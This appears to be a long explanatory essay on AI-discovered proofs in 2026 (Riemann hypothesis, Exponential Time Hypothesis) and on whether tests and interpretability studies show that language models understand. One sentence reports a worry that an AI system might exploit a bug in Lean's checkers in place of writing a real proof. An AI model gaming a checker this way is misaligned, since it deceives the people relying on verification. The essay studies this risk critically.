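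The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that we can't predict exactly where the next prime number will be, but we can predict how common primes are on average, and that under the hypothesis the actual count never strays far from this prediction. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, while the usual formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error at this size must be less than 550. Riemann stated it in terms of a function called zeta, whose inputs are complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line.

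On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Alpöge chose to adapt an argument that had settled a simpler relative of the hypothesis, and he guided Claude towards a setting where the argument might work. Claude supplied much of the technical knowledge of that setting and proposed repeating a construction called a theta lift about √X times when dealing with primes up to X. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

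*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first, which is the hard one, uses the theta lifts to put an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers across very long ranges. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would push these sums over the limit somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists. The third rules out zeros to the left, because the zeros are symmetrical about the line.

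Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that somebody has checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The Lean proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later said that this was a joke and the actual length is about 60,000 pages.

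The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then checked every step. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

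Specialists can't yet say much about how original the proof's ideas are. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026) quotes him in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and judges the proof too long and rough to tell whether it contains either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. This suggests that it relies at least partly on new connections.

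### Two results about hard problems

OpenAI had released hundreds of results in October. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted these results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of expert guidance.

Two of OpenAI's October results concern how hard it is for a computer to solve certain problems. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, a clue might be that y is 3 hours after x on a seven-hour clock. If all the clues fit together, the puzzle is easy, because we can try each of the seven values for x and follow the clues. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when a few clues are wrong. More exactly, it is that when there are enough possible values, it is NP-hard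 to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the clues can hold together from those in which hardly any can. A fast method for doing this would then give a fast method for a huge class of other problems.

Many results about approximation depend on this conjecture. Suppose we want to divide the people in a network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A known method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even a slightly higher percentage is NP-hard.

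OpenAI released its system's proof on 6 October, with a version that Lean can check. Aaronson discusses the proof in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), where he reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. This is the strongest judgement of novelty a specialist has made about any of the three results, and it counts against the idea that such systems only recombine arguments from their training data.

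The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether any choice of true or false for each letter satisfies them all. With 100 letters there are about 10^30 choices. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but according to the hypothesis, the number of steps must always grow at least as fast as 2^(δn), where n is the number of letters and δ is some fixed number greater than zero. To refute it, someone would have to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, as √n does.

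OpenAI released such a method on 26 October, with a proof in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. A machine had found something that many researchers assumed did not exist when they built results on the hypothesis.

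### What this shows about insight

None of these proofs refutes Lucas or Penrose. Lean is a formal system that meets Gödel's conditions, so if it is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose also wouldn't deny that, by checking every possible string of symbols, shortest first, a computer could find any proof that Lean accepts. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, so nobody could do this in practice.

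It was therefore reasonable to think that mathematicians avoid this search through a kind of insight that no program could match. The machine proofs show that finding proofs of very hard theorems doesn't require non-computable insight. Claude found its algorithm for 3-SAT by multiplying and adding numbers on a digital computer.

The objection that the insight came from people has some force for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge chose the direction, but much less for 3-SAT. A supporter of Penrose could add that language models learn from text in which earlier mathematicians recorded their insights. But human students learn from the same books, and nobody had written down the new algorithm. The results don't rule out that people find proofs by a non-computable process and machines find them another way, but they remove one reason to believe it.

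Proof checking also shows how machines and people deal with the limit that Gödel found. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs found in Lean's checkers during 2026, and a worry that an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, this guarantee is relative to set theory. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency, so a guarantee has to assume something more. Mathematicians who trust set theory are in the same position, since they can't prove it consistent without assuming something at least as doubtful.

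### Who understands the proof?

The program that checks a Lean proof does not need to understand it, because it only applies fixed rules to symbols, like Dennett's clerk comparing rows of nines. Whether the system that found the proof understands it is a separate question. Claude proposed steps that worked in an unfamiliar setting, which is some evidence that it grasped connections. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check. The shorter proof is also evidence of understanding, because somebody or something had to work out which parts of the argument matter, although some of the original may have been repetition.

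Other evidence is less favourable. The mathematician Najib Idrissi, who uses language models constantly in research, complains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that their explanations spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. If a student wrote like this, we would doubt that they had seen what made the proof work. But some excellent mathematicians also explain things badly, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

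People knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before any of them understood why. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". This put them in the position of Grimm's student, who accepts a proof on the teacher's word. They still had to understand the statement itself. Idrissi points out that when a proof assistant accepts a formal statement, someone must still check that it expresses the mathematics people care about.

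### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof ought to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that made it true, and these ideas could be passed on to others. This gives a proof its special authority. Mathematicians may trust colleagues about results in other fields, but can in principle check a proof for themselves. A computer can check a formal proof mechanically, whether or not anyone finds it intelligible. If nobody can follow the proof, we have to trust the programs that checked it and the people who wrote them. The argument does not depend on doubts about the proof checker Lean.

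De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why they are convincing anyway is that somebody could, in principle, turn them into formal proofs. This can suggest that the formal proof is the real one and the readable proof only a sketch of it, an ideal that De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should reconsider given the flood of machine proofs. Their case is persuasive as an account of what mathematicians value, but less so as a reason to withhold the word "proof". A proof also serves to establish that a theorem is true, and this proof of the Riemann hypothesis does that better than most. Yates notes that hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis. All of them now hold without that assumption, however few people can follow the argument.

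The dispute began before the Riemann proof. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan summarises it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). According to the declaration, mathematics exists to gain understanding and pass it on to future generations, and companies that race to solve open problems may damage the community that produces them. The medallists also worried about plagiarism, rushed announcements and results that appear faster than anyone can check and absorb them.

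Doğan agrees about the purpose of mathematics but finds the declaration unsatisfying. Universities and journals have always rewarded mathematicians for producing results, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for a change in what the profession rewards.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in the same collection that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, then numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of certain symmetries, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians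 also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, and Nguyen sees building on a machine's proof as an extension of this practice.

He also compares the machine proofs to satellite navigation. Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody is sorry that a phone can now do it. The comparison works for someone who only wants to use a theorem, as a sailor only wants to know the ship's position, but it works badly for someone who wants to know why the theorem is true. His historical point is stronger, though different people understood different parts of the proof about finite simple groups, whereas much of Alpöge's proof was in a form that nobody had read when he released it.

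That may not last. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with help from three AI systems, although it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), a short derivation that leaves one estimate unproved. Researchers took only days to simplify the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has, as McBurnett quotes him, "its right proof rather than its first proof". Machines may help digest proofs too, but a mathematician who wants to understand why the Riemann Hypothesis is true will still have to follow the explanation.

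## Whether behaviour can show that a machine understands

In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic. Asked to add two numbers, Hans tapped out the sum with a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in 1904 a committee of experts found no sign of trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and hardly ever right otherwise. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then straightened up a little, without realising it, when the taps reached the right number.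 Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they straightened up. When Pfungst took the horse's part, he could answer people's questions by watching for the same movements.

Hans got his sums right by skilfully reading people, not by adding. More correct answers in front of people who knew them would never have shown this, because both explanations predicted correct answers. With language models, the question is likewise whether understanding explains a model's answers better than some shortcut does. Understanding here means being able to use what one knows, or grasping how things connect.

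### Why altered questions tell us more

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor had concluded that the student understood arithmetic, but now wonders about cheating, or about answers memorised from questions that the tutor reuses. People argue in the same way about language models:

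1. If a model has a certain ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of one of these types.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

This argument from brittle performance doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. How much a result should change our confidence depends on the task. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model understands percentages and that it only copies the pattern of common textbook problems. Suppose also that a model that understands would pass 95% of familiar problems, while one that copies would pass 90%. If our model passes a familiar problem, we multiply the odds that it understands by 95/90, which raises them only slightly, from 1:1 to about 1.06:1.

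Now we change the problem so that the textbook pattern usually gives a wrong answer. A model that understood would still pass 95% of the time, but one that copied would pass only 20%. If our model passes, we multiply the odds by 95/20, which brings them to about 5 to 1 in favour of understanding. If it fails, we multiply by 5/80, which brings them to 16 to 1 against.

When a machine solves an altered problem, that is evidence against only the shortcut we had in mind, because another shortcut might also work on the altered problem. Block's imaginary machine, which has a stored reply to everything, would pass any such test, though no real machine could store that many replies. It therefore helps to alter questions in several ways, as Pfungst did when he used both blinkers and questioners who didn't know the answer.

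### Defining a concept and using it

A short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question exposes the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the exam no longer shows understanding if a language model can misunderstand in ways that no person would. The model might then give all the answers that would show understanding in a person and still not understand the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

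In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, said it didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways: to judge whether examples fitted it, to write examples that met certain conditions, and to edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks. They misjudged examples about 28% of the time. The reported failure rate for judging examples is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1.

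The researchers also asked each model to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. o3-mini, a 2025 model trained to reason before answering, did so under 2% of the time.

People who can define a sonnet often can't write one, so failing to use a concept after defining it correctly doesn't always show a lack of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Their reply is convincing when the mistake is a missing rhyme, but for the harder tasks it would help to know how often people fail after giving a correct definition.

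All seven models are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to use each rule in five other ways: write a program for it, tell correct examples from spoiled ones, make a new example, repair a spoiled one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

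The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21–58% of them. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five on 1–8%. Part of the drop comes from combining tests, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. Most of the models also ran on settings that limited how much they reasoned. But combining tests can't explain why models often contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it. In 2026, therefore, there was still a gap between stating a rule and using it, at least on these puzzles.

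### The right answer by another rule

A model can also pass a test by using a rule that the test's designers never thought of. ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles in the style of ARC, built around ideas such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 fell well short of people on it. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 got 77% right, against 73% for people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rule as well as their answer.

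In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick out the colour in the middle. The models received the grids as numbers, with each number standing for a colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, put them in order and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but the order of the numbers was arbitrary, since any number could have stood for any colour.

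About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about another 19% of people's rules. A model's stated rule might also differ from whatever produced its answer, but the two matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

An unintended rule that fits the examples isn't a mistake, and people who saw numbers instead of pictures might have found some of the same rules. The researchers therefore replaced the digits that encode ARC puzzles with symbols such as & and @. This leaves every puzzle the same, but the accuracy of the newer GPT-5.2 fell substantially. The drop suggests that the model had relied partly on the digits, though unfamiliar strings of symbols may also be harder for a model to process.

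*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, and tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Someone who has grasped a puzzle's rule should rarely get the next grid wrong, so a single correct grid is weak evidence that a model has grasped it. The leading commercial models might do much better, but the same caution applies to any score based on one or two grids per puzzle.

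### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn this force law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect.

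They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network's answers for the rest were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, so distance made no difference. A simple method given the true positions, speeds and masses led to Newton's law every time, so the data contained enough information to recover it.

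The network could predict orbits, but it couldn't use what it had learned to answer a closely related question that someone who understood gravity could answer. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that chose legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors during training so that the network would learn to handle its own errors. They used probes, which are small models trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. The probes could read the shape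 of the ellipse almost perfectly when the network was given 100 earlier positions, but when it was given only two, they could read the force almost perfectly instead. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training on prediction alone did not favour Newton's law. This weakens any claim that such networks can't find physical laws. But all the planets in Liu's experiment orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network didn't need to learn how force depends on mass. And reading the force with a probe doesn't show that the network could use it for a new task, which Vafa's test required.

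Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had surely read about Newton's law many times. They gave each model the orbits of five planets, with the force at ten points on each orbit, and asked for the forces at the remaining points. Most of the results were poor. But the instructions called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to guess what the numbers represented, and a person might not have thought of gravity either. It remains open whether the language models of 2026 would do better.

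### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested models on puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and eight need 255.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared models that write out their reasoning with ordinary versions that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain length, both kinds failed every time.

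Levesque credits a person with knowing how to add because her method extends to longer lists. By that standard, a model that can move three disks but not ten doesn't know how to solve the puzzle. But writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake takes more than knowing how to solve it. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which its human author credits to the language model Claude Opus, attributed such failures to limits on the length of the models' answers. It also pointed out that some of the Apple puzzles had no solution. It argued that such tests can't tell "reasoning from typing".

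Later experiments supported each side in part. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so that answer length no longer mattered. The model still failed at around eight disks. But in another of the Apple puzzles, about getting pairs of people across a river, it solved versions with more than a hundred pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models made one move at a time and saw the result before choosing the next, and they began to fail at the same point as before. Limits on answer length therefore don't fully explain the failures with disks.

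Those failures are now mostly of historical interest. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. It prompted a language model for one move at a time, repeated each prompt several times and chose the move by vote. The researchers had supplied the rule for choosing each move, so the system's success shows only that models can carry out a long procedure reliably. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are better evidence that models can discover one. They contain far longer chains of exact steps than the eight-disk puzzle requires, although a proof checker was available to catch mistakes.

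### Failures that hide an ability

Someone can have an ability and still fail a test of it because they are tired or misread the question. Cognitive scientists call the ability competence and the test result performance. Grzankowski and colleagues use this distinction to defend language models, which were once notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its mistake reflects a limit on its input more than an inability to count.

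People make systematic mistakes too. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the story was changed so that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases the question calls up a familiar answer too quickly.

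The comparison is fair, but most people notice the mistake when we ask them to read the question again, which is why we don't conclude that they know nothing about Noah. Defenders of language models need the same kind of evidence, showing that a model succeeds once an obstacle is removed.

When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, it produced the correct grid 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so accuracy alone would make the model look worse than it was. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can often say what a character in a story believes but fail to apply this to another question. Asking the questions differently closed part of the gap. The gap also varied widely between sets of stories, and on one set a model was better at applying beliefs than at stating them.

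### When the defence can't fail

If a defender can blame every failure on performance, no test can show that a model lacks an ability. The defender therefore has to say what is getting in the way and predict that the model will succeed without it. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it doesn't receive them separately, it should count them correctly when we put spaces between them. If it still gets the answer wrong, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Saying only that a question was confusing doesn't tell us what to change.

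Hans failed when he wore blinkers, and he also failed without them when the questioner didn't know the answer. Von Osten could reasonably have objected that the blinkers upset his horse, but the questioner's ignorance could hardly have upset him.

If every failure can be excused, success is no longer evidence of understanding. In the invented example, suppose a defender says that even a model that understood percentages might pass only 20% of the altered problems. A model that copies passes at the same rate, so neither a pass nor a failure changes the odds that the model understands. If the defender says 60% instead, a pass triples those odds and a failure halves them.

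Sceptics can make their view just as hard to test. Whenever a model answers an altered question correctly, they can say it must have seen something similar in training. Sometimes it has, and changing only the names in a familiar story doesn't make a new problem. But people also rely on problems they have met before, and Grzankowski and colleagues think a sceptic should be able to say how new a question has to be.

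The two sides may also disagree about which ability a test measures. Claude's rule about the second smallest number shows that it missed the idea of a middle, which is what the puzzle was about. It doesn't show that Claude can't find a rule that fits a set of examples, since it had found one. If both sides say beforehand which ability they mean and what would count as having it, a test can settle more of their disagreement. But two explanations may predict the same answer to every question anyone has thought to ask, as they did for Hans until Pfungst tested him. Then we need to find a question for which they predict different answers, or examine the mechanism.

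## What researchers have found inside language models

Researchers can record every number a language model calculates and change any of them to see what happens, whereas Pfungst could only watch Clever Hans from the outside. So far, researchers have worked out in detail what the numbers do in a few very small networks, but only in parts of larger ones. Their findings mainly concern understanding as a grasp of how things connect, and less so understanding as a grasp of meaning.

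Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from these findings that language models can have three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions or appearances of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and tracks those facts as they change. Principled understanding relies on a compact procedure instead of memorised facts.

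### Features, probes and interventions

At each layer, a model's activations for a token form a long list of numbers. We can think of the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as that the text is about a bridge. Many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the further the point lies in the "bridge" direction, the more strongly the activations represent that the text is about a bridge.

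On the usual view, a model has many more features than neurons (its individual calculating units), so it can't give each feature its own neuron. It can instead represent them as directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions nearly at right angles to each other, and only a few features matter for any one text. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-create the model's activations from a much larger set of units while using only a few at a time. They then judge what a unit responds to by looking at the texts that make it most active.

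Researchers use a probe to find out whether a model registers something they chose in advance, such as that a text is about a politician. They run the model on many labelled texts and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and adds a constant, and a positive total means "yes". With only two activations, it might double the first, subtract the second and subtract 1. Activations of 3 and 1 then give 4, meaning yes, while 1 and 3 give −2, meaning no. A non-linear probe is a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns.

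A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations so that the probe would give a different reading, then checking whether the model's output changes to match.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to the model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe how this feature became active in response to text that named or merely described the bridge, text about it in other languages, and pictures of it. Other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model steered every conversation to the bridge. When asked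 about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and sweeping cables.

This is Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding. The evidence that the model connects the bridge's many appearances is good, since a photograph has no words in common with a description. The intervention shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not what it ordinarily contributes. Nothing in normal use pushes the feature to ten times its maximum, and claiming to be a bridge is hardly a sensible use of the concept.

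In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", although the model also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. We wouldn't expect that answer from a model that had only memorised the original sentence.

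### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show what the board looks like, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

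In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as "E3". The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

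They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. This gap suggests that Othello-GPT had computed the board. If the non-linear probe, which is itself a network, had instead computed it from traces of the moves, it should have done well on the untrained network too.

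Li and colleagues altered the model's activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. It made even fewer errors on altered boards that no legal game could reach, so it can't have been recalling positions from training.

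Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc was "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" a turn later, so a probe based on one fixed "black" direction would do badly. The researchers could turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, and the model then made 0.10 errors per position.

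These experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board internally, since it has states that carry information about the discs and uses them to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts when the board is nearly full and most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues' results with Othello also suggest that a network may keep only as much of the board as its task requires.

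The basic result holds for more than one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game for *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

### Does a climate model understand jet streams?

Beckmann and Queloz treat Othello-GPT as a case of state-of-the-world understanding, but they discuss an objection credited to an anonymous reviewer. A climate model calculates wind, temperature and pressure at points all over the globe. Jet streams, narrow bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, appear in its results even if no variable stands for one. Another program could find them in the numbers, much as a probe finds the discs in Othello-GPT, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams.

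Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can read the Othello board, so the network must store it in a simple form. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so their arrangement resembles the board. However, Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of this pattern even with an untrained network. Finally, Beckmann and Queloz point out that editing the stored board changes the moves the network predicts.

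These replies don't clearly separate the network from the climate model. We can read the wind at any point directly from the climate model's numbers, its grid is laid out like the globe, and shifting the jet stream in the model would shift the storms it forecasts. But this suggests only that climate models represent the wind, which hardly anyone would deny. They can't use that representation for anything except calculating the weather that comes next.

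Othello-GPT is nearly as limited. It can in a sense answer "what if?" questions, since it gives the right moves for an altered board. But researchers have to pose these questions by changing its activations, and it can output only squares. At most, it has a modest grasp of how discs and legal moves are connected. A model that could also explain a move or point out a player's mistake would have a much stronger claim to understand the game.

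### Learning to add on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how a one-layer network did modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 came to 13 instead of 126. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network repeatedly on 30% of them.

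The network soon got all of its training sums right but did badly on the rest. It had memorised the answers, in effect building a lookup table. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on sums it had never seen jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement "grokking".

Inside the network, the change was more gradual. For the first 1,400 passes, it only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it developed a general method alongside the memorised answers, but did no better on new sums. It began to get new sums right as it lost the memorised answers over several thousand more passes. Training penalised large weights, and the general method used smaller weights than memorising did. Without this penalty or something like it, the networks never made the change.

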